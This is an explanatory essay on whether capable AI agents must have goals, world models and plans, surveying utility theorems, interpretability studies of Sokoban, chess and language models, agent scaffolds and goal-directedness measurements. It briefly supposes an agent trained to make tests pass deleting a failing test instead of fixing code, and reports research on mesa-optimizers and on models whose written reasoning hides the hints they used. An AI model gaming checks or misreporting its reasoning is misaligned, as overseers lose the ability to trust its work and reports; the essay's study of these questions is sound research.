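Suppose a robot would rather deliver a parcel today than tomorrow, and tomorrow than never. Give today a utility of 1 and never a utility of 0. If the robot is indifferent between delivering tomorrow for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of today and a 30 per cent chance of never, tomorrow has a utility of 0.7. This number summarises the robot's choices, but the theorem does not imply that the robot contains it.

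In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended this approach to agents that don't know the probabilities. If their preferences meet a longer list of conditions, one can infer both a utility function and a set of beliefs, which is a kind of world model. But Richens and colleagues point out that these beliefs needn't be true. It may even be possible to assign beliefs and utilities to a machine that has learned nothing and acts at random. Their theorem recovers the real probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real world. If one assumes instead that the agent does well as judged by its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate.

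Some writers on AI risk have argued that advanced systems will act as if they were maximising expected utility, because systems that don't will waste resources. Suppose a robot prefers the library to the office, the office to the workshop and the workshop to the library, and will pay a penny to exchange its destination for one it prefers. After three exchanges it is back where it started and has lost three pennies. A capable system would presumably learn to avoid such losses.

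Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that this conclusion is empty, because *any* behaviour maximises some utility function. For any machine, one can define:

*u*(history) = 1 if every action in the history is what the machine would do, and 0 otherwise

A robot that only twitches maximises this function perfectly. So does the robot that pays to go round in circles, if its utility depends on the exchanges it makes and not just on where it ends up. So the fact that an AI maximises utility doesn't show that it has a goal in any interesting sense, let alone one it would defend.

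The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a different objection in 2023, arguing that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid choosing something worse than they could have had. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage show only what follows if an agent meets their conditions.

Completeness is the condition he doubts most. Suppose a robot prefers the library with a small tip to the library without one, but has no preference between the office and either of these. Its preferences are incomplete, because if it were indifferent between the office and the library without a tip, adding the tip would make it prefer the library. It might exchange the library with a tip for the office, and then the office for the library without a tip, losing the tip. But it can avoid this loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down.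 Its preferences then do it no harm, even though no utility function represents them.

The best reply to Shah is to let the utility depend only on effects on the world, such as how many parcels arrive, and not on which movements the robot makes. Those effects are what concern people who worry about goal-driven AI. Suppose the aim is to deliver as many urgent parcels as possible on one battery charge. A robot that spends 12 minutes on one distant parcel in the morning, then skips three parcels in the afternoon that would take 4 minutes each, could have delivered two more with the same charge. To avoid such waste, it has to act as if it valued its minutes consistently, a constraint that a twitching robot wouldn't meet.

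The restriction also makes the description useful, because a short statement like "It delivers as many urgent parcels as it can" lets us predict a lot of behaviour. We can't predict anything from Shah's utility function until someone has written the whole policy into it.

This reply preserves the link between competence and consistency, but only by starting with an outcome that the agent is good at bringing about. It concerns what follows from having such a goal in the behavioural sense, not why a capable system must have one. It also doesn't answer Thornley, since an agent could be very good at avoiding waste while having no preference between some outcomes.

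None of the proved results shows that an agent must plan:

| Result | Goals | World models | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent structure problem (not yet a precise conjecture) | A proof would show that short policies which do well in varied environments represent what they value | They would contain a world model | They would plan with it |
| Good regulator theorem, 1970 | Assumes that the aim is a predictable outcome | The simplest of the best regulators responds only to the state of the system, which needn't involve predicting anything | No conclusion |
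| Repaired version with a limited memory, 2021 | Assumes a measure of success | The memory must match the best estimate of the system's state | No conclusion |
| World-model theorem, 2025 | The agent receives each goal as an input | The policy encodes what actions lead to, if the agent is competent at enough long goals | No conclusion |
| Theorem on immediate goals, 2025 | The agent receives each goal as an input | Not required | No conclusion |
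| Extension to chance and hidden states, 2026 | The agent receives each goal as an input | Still encoded, if the goals concern the true state of the world and have no deadline | No conclusion |
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | One can describe suitably consistent preferences with a utility function, which the agent needn't contain | Assumes known probabilities | No conclusion |
| Savage | As above | One can also ascribe beliefs, which may be false | No conclusion |

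## Do networks trained without a planner learn to plan?

No theorem shows that a capable agent must plan, but a network that starts without a planner could develop one during training if looking ahead brings more reward than memorised responses do. Researchers have looked for planning inside networks that solve puzzles and play chess, and more recently inside language models.

Planning requires comparing several possible actions by their results, but a network could instead select one continuation early and prepare for it without evaluating any others. A probe might predict future actions from the network's activations in either case, so a successful prediction isn't enough to show planning.

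### A network for Sokoban

In the game Sokoban, the player has to push every box onto a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 board.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained a network to play the puzzle game Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. The network earned a reward for each box it put on a target, a larger one for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step. Some earlier networks for such puzzles had parts that imitated a planning procedure, but this team used only general-purpose parts. Their main network has three layers, which run three times, or for three *ticks*, before every move. Its memory carries over between ticks and between moves, and has the same layout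 as the board, with a set of numbers for each square.

After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99 per cent of the ordinary test levels, which it hadn't seen in training. In the same test, a network with a built-in component for simulating future moves solved 84 per cent.

Guez and colleagues judged the network by its behaviour rather than by looking for a plan inside it. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data and do better with more time to think. To test the effect of time, they kept the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network went on running. This improved its results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 per cent. A lookup table couldn't benefit in this way, but the extra steps might have helped without any planning, for example by giving information more time to spread across the board.

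### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network of the same design and did examine its internal workings. They counted a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

They guessed that a plan for Sokoban would consist of information about individual squares, and trained probes to read two things about each one:

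- the direction from which the player will next step onto the square
- the direction in which the player will next push a box off it.

Each probe had five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. It read only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for the square, and its 160 adjustable weights gave it little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. Probes given the board instead of the network's activations did much worse. Probes that also read the eight surrounding squares did hardly any better, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

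The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form routes from boxes to targets. The routes are incomplete at the start of a level and grow over the ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one example, the arrows first followed a direct but blocked route, then changed to a longer one. In another, the network changed its intended target for a box. These examples suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but they don't show what caused each change.

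Bush and colleagues also kept the player still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the arrows matched the network's later moves increasingly well, on average across 1,000 levels. The team then checked copies of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training. Copies whose plans the probes could read well also tended to gain more from extra time, as one would expect if the network uses that time to improve its plan.

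To test whether the plan affects behaviour, the team edited it. A probe has a list of weights *w* for each of its five answers. Adding one of these lists to the activations *g* at a square pushes the network towards representing that answer there:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*

The team built levels with a short route and a long one, and the network normally took the short route. They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route and the weights for one direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random lists of numbers of similar size instead.

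| Layer edited | Player took the long route | With random numbers | Player pushed the box along the long route | With random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| Second | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| Third | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The researchers marked a direction only at the start of the long route, and the network worked out the rest. Each arrow is therefore probably not just a stored reaction to its square. However, the team had designed these simple levels for the purpose.

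*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) tested similar probes on hard levels from the standard collection. The probe for boxes predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. When the researchers edited the network's representation of a box's direction, the network made the new move 49 per cent of the time. The rate was about 82 per cent if they counted a success whenever any of the three alternative directions worked. The edits seemed to work only when the new move wouldn't obviously leave the box stuck.

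The 2024 study also explained why the network's player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. These circles mostly come early in a level, and the plan improves about 60 per cent faster during them than at other times. Forcing the player to stand still for the first six steps removed about three-quarters of the early circles. The researchers also trained new versions of the network with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller that penalty was, the more these versions stood still instead of walking in circles. Training therefore seems to have produced a network that delays irreversible moves until it has a better plan.

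None of this shows that the network compares plans. Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished a plan, a sequence of future actions, from a search, which produces several possible plans and picks the one with the best predicted result. They found good evidence for a plan but no number inside the network that measured how good each plan was. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search, which would mean it prepares only one plan and repairs it when necessary.

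### How the routes grow

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later study by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), gives a reason to doubt that conclusion. It traced how the network's weights build a plan. The network's memory consists of 96 grids, each with one number for every square of the board. The researchers found that 59 of them record future movements. In a "push right" grid, for example, a high number on a square means that when a box gets there, the player will push it right. Erasing what these 59 grids had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37.

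A route develops as follows:

1. The picture of the board sets up short pieces of route next to the boxes and targets.
2. The weights extend each piece by copying high numbers to neighbouring squares, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. The weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route turns mainly when it can't continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights carry these back along the route and erase its last few steps, which lets another route grow.
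4. If two routes require different pushes from the same square, each weakens the other until only the stronger one remains.

To test the last step, the researchers used a level with two equally good routes for a box. Both routes were active at first, and then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the weights through which the routes compete, both stayed active.

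The network usually takes shorter routes, although the numbers in the grids don't measure length. Shorter routes connect first and can then suppress longer ones. If a route grows by one square at each end on every tick, a gap of six squares closes after three ticks and a gap of ten after five. The researchers used this timing effect to make the network take the longer of two routes.

This meets the definition of planning. The network develops several routes before it acts, uses information about where each push would take a box, and keeps a route that reaches a target. The weights therefore contain part of a world model, although nobody built one in. But the network compares routes crudely, based largely on which one connects first, and the researchers didn't find a simulation of the whole board after each push.

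Taufeeque and colleagues also describe the network as the first known *mesa-optimizer* that acts as an agent. The term, which AI safety researchers introduced in 2019, means a trained system that has learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning. Some worry that such a goal could differ from the one its makers trained it for. The two differ slightly here, because training penalised every step but the numbers that represent a route do not reflect its length. The network still learned to put boxes on targets, and the picture of each level shows where the targets are.

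The plans are long, but the domain is very narrow. The weights extend routes from one square to the next on a grid, which wouldn't help with a problem that has no grid. Even in Sokoban, the network in the 2024 study failed on simple zigzag levels of 16 by 16 squares or more, however much time it had to compute. The later team made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, and the network then solved a level of 40 by 40 squares. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in another type of network, but they said it was still unknown whether a general-purpose agent could learn to plan in any environment.

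### Looking ahead in chess

The Sokoban network can keep improving its plan from one move to the next, but a chess transformer without a search program has to choose its move in a single pass through its layers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether such a transformer could look ahead within that pass. They used the network from Leela Chess Zero with its usual search program switched off. The network has 15 layers and a separate list of activations for each square of the board. It has no built-in planner, but it learned from Leela's searches, so its training depended more on planning than the Sokoban network's did.

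Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that were hard to judge at a glance. They started with 900,000 puzzles, discarded those that a weaker network could solve, and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network got right. In one, the player sacrifices a knight, the opponent's pawn takes it, and the player's rook gives checkmate on the square h4. The team counts each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third.

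If the network looks ahead, the activations for h4 should matter before it has even moved the knight. To test this, the researchers changed a detail of the position, such as by adding a piece, so that the network's preferred move changed. They then copied the activations for one square from the changed position into the original and measured how far this reduced the probability *p* of the right first move. Their measure was the fall in the log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Changing the square where the third move ends, in the tenth layer, reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average. For a move with a probability of 50 per cent, that means a fall to 13 per cent:

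ln(0.5 / 0.5) − 1.88 = −1.88 ≈ ln(0.13 / 0.87)

The researchers also tested the squares not involved in the first move, the third move or the change to the position. Even the most important of these squares in each puzzle produced an average fall of only 0.55.

In some puzzles, the researchers traced the information back to the first move. Transformers have components called attention heads, which pass information between positions in the input. One head often passed information from the third move's square to the first move's square. This link depends on one number out of about 1.5 million of its kind. Setting that number to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent.

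Other heads seem to compute what a piece could do once it has moved. Some, for example, pass information along the lines on which a rook can travel. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers blocked these heads from passing on information from the rook's destination square. Blocking information in this way, for various pieces, reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles. Finally, a probe identified the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

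This is good evidence that the network looked ahead to one of its own later moves. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one sequence of moves in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several. The network might sometimes recognise a familiar combination and recall the first and third moves together. The result for the rook heads makes recall less likely to be the full explanation, because it suggests that the network also uses the consequences of the later move.

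*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reported that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this depends heavily on the position. The paper also found evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves, which is closer to planning. But a network could consider several sequences and still choose its move for some reason other than where they lead.

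*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* gives evidence that networks trained without a planner sometimes learn to plan. It works out which move a chess network would choose at each layer if the later layers added nothing. The network solved 8,648 hard puzzles in an intermediate layer but got them wrong in its final answer, compared with 23,601 puzzles of similar difficulty that it solved. The puzzles it got wrong showed the usual signs of look-ahead, and nearly half of them ended in checkmate. In 87 per cent of the puzzles it got wrong, the correct line involved giving up a piece or pawn, and the final layers tend to favour safer moves.

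To test whether this caution was responsible, the researchers changed the activations so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong. In a general collection of 10,000 puzzles, the same change corrected 519 wrong answers and made 129 correct answers wrong.

The network has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. The researchers used it to rate the positions after the right move and after the move the network had chosen. The right move got the higher rating in 97 per cent of the puzzles the network had got wrong, so if the network had compared the two moves by this rating, it would nearly always have played the right one. In these puzzles, it had looked ahead along the winning line but chose its move on some other basis. Leela's network therefore has some of the parts of a planner,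 in one game and over a few moves, but it doesn't reliably use them to choose its moves.

### A rhyme in advance

A language model may write out a plan before it acts. It might also plan in its activations without showing the plan in its text, which researchers call latent planning. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for latent planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote the rhyming line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

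The researchers found a feature for "rabbit" that was active before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed it, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they replaced it with a feature for "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green", which didn't rhyme. The changes affected words in the middle of the line as well as the last one, so the model chose earlier words to suit a target word rather than just finding a rhyme at the end.

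Lindsey's team found strong evidence that the model prepared for a word about seven words away. They also saw signs that it had more than one possible rhyme available, including "habit". But they didn't show that it chose between the rhymes by comparing the lines they would lead to. It could have picked "rabbit" simply because the word rhymes with "grab it" and goes well with carrots.

### "An" before "accountant"

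Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the rhyme result into a definition. To count as latent planning, a model must have an internal representation of a word or idea that does two things:

- it causes the model to write that word or idea later (forward planning)
- it causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

The paper criticises earlier studies that treated a successful probe as evidence of planning. If a model always printed the same word, a probe could predict all its future output, but the model wouldn't be planning. Forward planning, in which a model's representation of a later word causes it to write that word, isn't enough to show planning either. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already have "Austin" in its activations, and removing it may stop the model from writing "Austin" later. But the model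 would probably have written "is" next even without "Austin" in its activations.

Hanna and Ameisen therefore looked for sentences in which the next word depends on the one after it. One begins "Someone who handles financial records is". The model should write "an" if it is going to write "accountant", so it needs some information about the noun before choosing the article. Another is "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the next word should be "is" because only one dog remains.

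They gave these tasks to five language models from the Chinese company Alibaba's open Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. All five usually wrote "a" where it was right, but the two smallest did so by always choosing "a", which is often right because "a" is much more common than "an". Only the model with 14 billion parameters wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it. The smaller models could work out the number in the dog sentences but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

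Hanna and Ameisen used *transcoders*, additional networks that break a model's activity into features that are easier to interpret. They found that features for the upcoming noun, such as "accountant", activated features for choosing the article. Setting the noun features to zero made the models worse at writing "an". Multiplying them by five in cases a model had got wrong greatly improved its answers. This worked even in the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, so they seem to have a weaker version of the same mechanism. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", where a model can rely on the more common word.

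A simpler explanation is that the feature for "accountant" directly raises the probability of "an", because the two words often appear together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by strengthening the noun features while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so most of the influence must pass through other features. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but that is harder to believe of "is 1 dog", where the verb depends on the result of a calculation.

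These results meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition, but that definition doesn't require a model to consider alternatives. Someone who handles financial records could be "an accountant" or "a bookkeeper". A model that compared the two phrases and chose one would be planning in the fuller sense, but the experiment shows only that the model prepares for a noun two words ahead.

In a longer test, Hanna and Ameisen gave the models the first lines of 985 rhyming couplets. The larger models found a rhyme more than half the time, and models often identified one in advance. But even the large models seldom planned far ahead, and they showed no backward planning like Claude's. Hanna and Ameisen found some preparation when they pushed the models towards a particular word in ordinary prose, and it increased with model size. The ability to reach the word developed faster than the ability to prepare for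 it.

### Readable but not used

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where in the text a model stores information about a coming rhyme, and whether it uses that information. Suppose the first line of a couplet ends in "fright" and the second will end in "night". The model could choose the rhyme at the line break, before it starts the second line, or it could look back at "fright" when it reaches the rhyming word.

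Ma and Rui tested models with up to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Probes on the largest model in each family could often predict the final word of the second line from the activations at the line break. Probes on the first words of the second line did worse. The gap was generally wider in larger models, as one might expect if larger models plan more.

They then tested whether the models use this information by replacing the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In the Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, this made the second line end with the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time, though the uncertainty range is 48 to 78 per cent because the figure comes from only five pairs of prompts. The change had almost no effect in any other model, so although these models had information about the rhyme at the line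 break, they didn't rely on it to produce the rhyme.

Changing the activations at the last word of the first line did affect them. This result is harder to interpret, because replacing those activations would change the ending whether the model had already chosen "night" at "fright" or was only storing "fright" as the word to rhyme with later.

According to Ma and Rui, Maar and colleagues had reached a similar result in 2026 with a different kind of intervention. In most of the open models they tested, with up to 30 billion parameters, the place that controlled the rhyme stayed at the last word of the first line. These studies show that what Lindsey's team found in Claude isn't typical of models that can rhyme. They don't refute that finding, because they were done on other models, one of which did resemble Claude.

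Even in the Gemma model, the intervention gave weaker evidence of planning than the one on Claude. Ma and Rui traced much of the effect to five attention heads that carry information from "fright" to the line break, but they measured only whether the line ended with the other rhyme. The activations at the line break might specify only a sound. If the model doesn't choose the word until the end of the line, it has no particular word to prepare for in the middle.

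Rhyme is also an unusually favourable case, because the first line tells the model what the end of the second must sound like. Ma and Rui ran the same kind of probe on ordinary text, where it predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on word frequency. The rhyme in the couplets was also about eight tokens away on average. So these models don't seem to routinely prepare for specific words that far ahead, although they might represent the general direction of a passage in a way that such a probe would miss.

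Hanna and Ameisen's results suggest that larger models may plan more, and the strongest language models of 2026 are well beyond any in these experiments. But size can't be the only factor, because the Gemma model with 27 billion parameters used the line break and the Llama model with 70 billion didn't.

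## Where are the goals and plans in a language-model agent?

The experiments on rhymes and articles looked for plans in a network's activations while it wrote a line or two. A language-model agent may work on one task for hours, and its goals and plans can also be in text and ordinary software outside the network.

### One run of an agent

Suppose the owner of an online shop types: "Customers in Japan see the wrong delivery date. Fix this, but leave the payment code alone." A run might go as follows:

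1. The scaffold, the software around the model, stores the request. It adds a list of tools, such as searching the code, editing a file and running tests, and sends everything to the model as a prompt.
2. The model writes a plan: reproduce the error, find the code that calculates the date, correct it and run the tests.
3. The model writes a request to search the code for "delivery date". The scaffold checks that its rules permit the search, runs it and adds the result to the text.
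4. The model reads the longer text. The calculation is correct, but the server uses London time, so the model writes a new plan that starts by converting the time.
5. The model asks the scaffold to edit a file and run the tests. One test fails, so it tries another edit.
6. The run ends when the model writes that it has finished or when the scaffold reaches its limit on steps.

The network's weights stay the same during the run, and only the text changes. By step 5, the text includes the request, both plans and every result so far. If the owner starts a new run with a different request, the model has none of this text unless the scaffold saved some of it.

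*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) compares this arrangement to Descartes' division between mind and body. A trained model predicts text, and engineered software turns the text into actions. The software usually determines which tools exist, when to retry, when to stop and what to remember, and the model has this information only if the software puts it in the prompt. The paper argues that prediction in brains evolved to improve the control of action, and that the parts that predict are closely connected to those that move muscles and store memories. Because of the division in agents, a small change to a prompt's format can noticeably change what the same model does. Tests of whether a model can plan therefore often test the model and its software together.

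A goal can be in several parts of this system, and it is more explicit in some than in others:

| Place | Example | Is the goal explicit there? | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Fix the delivery date" | Yes. It is a distinct structure that the model can easily use, infer actions from and report | Edit the request |
| Written plan | "Convert the time first" | Yes, by the same criteria, but it is a common cause of later actions only if the model follows it | Edit the plan, which may have little effect |
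| Scaffold | An instruction to try again whenever a test fails | People can read it, but in Cummins's terms the software executes the rule without representing it | Edit the software |
| Activations | Perhaps a pattern that stands for the current target | Unknown without probes and interventions | Alter the activations |
| Weights | A tendency to keep working until the tests pass | Not as a statement. It could be tacit in Davies's sense if one mechanism produces it across many tasks | Retrain the model |

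Sutton's denial that language models have goals is hard to apply to this whole system, which has the owner's goal at least in the behavioural sense. It is harder to say what the weights contribute. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* points out that developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train models on long sequences of tool use. A model can then learn when to stop, which tool to choose and how to recover from a mistake. Engineers previously had to specify these things in the scaffold.

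Suppose training rewarded the shop's model whenever all the tests passed. The model could develop a general tendency to make tests pass, even though no prompt mentions it. This tendency would usually help the owner, but it might also lead the model to delete the last failing test if that were easier than fixing the code.

### How well do language models plan?

Early language models planned badly. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of tests by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, gave them formally described problems, such as rearranging stacks of blocks, so that a program could check each plan. They often failed with five blocks or fewer, and failed almost completely when researchers replaced the names of the actions and objects with meaningless ones. In 2024 Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't plan by themselves, but can suggest plans for other software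 to check.

The first part of that conclusion no longer holds for newer models, at least on problems of this kind. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new problems in eight domains. Some had hundreds of blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. The language models had no tools, and the strongest conventional planner in the comparison, Scorpion Maidu, had 30 minutes per problem.

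| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

The language models needed far more computing power than the planner. On the older and easier PlanBench problems, *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports an average of about 97 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash without help and 76.6 per cent for GPT-5-mini.

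A correct plan doesn't prove that the model compared alternatives. In block-stacking problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the stacks it needed, a short rule that requires no search. It solved all 45 problems in Spanner, where plans repeat the same few actions, but only 15 of 45 in Sokoban, where the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 22. But nobody knows such a short rule for Sokoban, and Gemini's written reasoning sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, which leaves room for a lot of search.

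Memory of similar puzzles may also have helped, because Gemini could often recognise Sokoban even with random names. But in the four domains it never recognised this way, the random names reduced its total by only seven problems.

These problems also come with a complete list of what each action requires and changes, so the prompt contains a perfect world model. An agent that repairs a website has no such list, so it has to discover some of the results of its actions as it works, and its first plan may be wrong.

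### Does the written plan control what the agent does?

The shop's owner can read the agent's plan, but something else may determine its actions. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in the reasoning that models write before they answer a question. In one kind of experiment, they ask a model the same question twice and add a hint the second time, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises experiments of this kind by Chen and colleagues, in which the rate at which models disclosed hints they had used was often below 20 per cent. Reinforcement learning that rewarded good results made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

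A model can also write reasoning that it doesn't use. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests for this by inserting errors into the reasoning and looking at what the model writes next. If someone changes "3 + 4 = 7" to "3 + 4 = 8" and the model still reaches the right total, it must have got the answer some other way. The paper found that how much the reasoning matters depends on the task's difficulty, as one would expect if a transformer needs written steps only for calculations too long for a single pass.

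Language-model agents often depart from the plans they write. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote a plan for each task and then worked in the usual loop, with the plan in the prompt. A program checked whether each agent carried out every step in the stated order, allowing extra actions in between. By this standard, the agents followed their plans in 12 to 68 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the type of task.

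In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the model Gemma-4-26B followed about 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, but only 5 per cent of those with six or seven. Some decline is inevitable, because a single missed step counts as failure. But if every step were equally likely to go as planned, the rate would have fallen only to about 36 per cent. The longer plans may also have been for harder chores.

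Leaving a plan can be sensible, for example if a mug turns out to be on the table instead of in the cupboard. Still, the agents did better when Oota and colleagues used software to enforce the plan's structure. The success rate rose from 48 to 92 per cent on the chores and from 36 to 44 per cent on a set of real software bugs. The most successful method for the chores carried out several candidate plans separately and picked the most promising result. This works in a simulation that can be restarted, but an agent can't take back an email it has sent to a customer. The scaffold also organises the comparison between results, so the combined system can compare plans even if the network never does so in a single pass.

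Agents can also follow a procedure that nobody has written down for them. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs in which agents based on four models tried to repair software. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, write a patch and check it. The study scored each run from 0 to 1 using three fractions:

compliance = ( phases covered × phases in order × freedom from extra phases )^(1/3)

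An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has covered two of the four phases in order and added no others. Its score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or 0.63.

When the researchers removed the plan from the prompt, the agents fixed fewer bugs. They fell back on workflows they had learned in training, which overlapped with the standard plan to varying degrees. Repeating the plan every five steps made the agents follow it more closely and fix more bugs, but agents given a poor plan did worse than agents given none. Adding phases to the plan, even sensible ones, could reduce success if they didn't fit how the model usually worked. The workflow in the weights resembles Cummins's rule about checking the plug, because it produces skilled behaviour without a statement of its purpose.

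Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, measured how long a plan keeps affecting a model's activations. They recorded an agent doing household chores, then replayed the same actions and observations to the model with the plan removed from the text. Before each action, they measured how much the activations differed between the two versions, on a scale where 0 means they point in the same direction. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the average difference fell from 0.453 before the first action after the plan to 0.110 before the second.

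This doesn't show that the plan had stopped mattering, because the two texts also differed in length and the agent's later remarks may have repeated parts of the plan in both versions. In another model, Qwen3, the difference grew over time. A separate test shows that agents need more than their plan, such as a record of where they put the potato they have to heat. The Llama agent succeeded in 56.7 per cent of runs with its full history, 22.0 per cent when the scaffold deleted most older messages, and 20.7 per cent when it deleted them but kept the plan.

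### Measuring goal-directedness

An agent that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its abilities and resources to achieve a given goal, and measure it as follows:

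goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, the model is given three to five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy, so a careful model will take several and average them. In a separate test, the researchers asked the model only to estimate a block's height. From its errors, they calculated how tall a tower it could build if it measured as carefully during the main task. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the model's measuring ability would allow 17, and its towers average 16.5. The model has gained 1.5 of a possible 2 centimetres over random, so it scores 0.75.

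Most of the eight models scored below the maximum on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when the estimate was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built its towers anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models' scores ranked them in roughly the same order across tasks, but this order differed from their ranking by performance, so the score seems to measure something besides ability.

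These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the test covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing something else it learned in training, such as finishing quickly. Everitt and colleagues mention this possibility, but their test can't detect such a goal.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, proposed a measure that doesn't require specifying a goal in advance. It is based on whether a policy is close to optimal for many *sparse* reward functions, which give a reward in only a few situations. This restriction helps answer Shah's objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function, because a sparse function can't reward every action separately. But Xu and Rivera tested their definition only in very small artificial environments.

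In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found signs that an agent was drawn towards something its prompt did not make useful. They had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate mazes written as text. It made more mistakes in larger mazes and in those with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

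The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, much as nausea made the pellets worthless to Adams and Dickinson's rats. The agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. This looks more like a habit from training than a goal the agent worked out from the maze, since keys in stories and games are usually useful.

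Probes on the model's activations recovered a rough map, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, as well as some of the agent's upcoming moves. The activations contained more about the layout and later moves before the model wrote its reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with the map, but the probes had to be fairly complex to recover it, and only an intervention could show that it guides the moves.

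### Do longer tasks bring more wanting?

Soares claimed that the ability to do long tasks goes together with wanting things in the behaviourist sense. Language models have since become much better at long tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's *50 per cent time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. The figures below are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), except the last, which METR added to its chart in May 2026.

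| Model | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 214 minutes |
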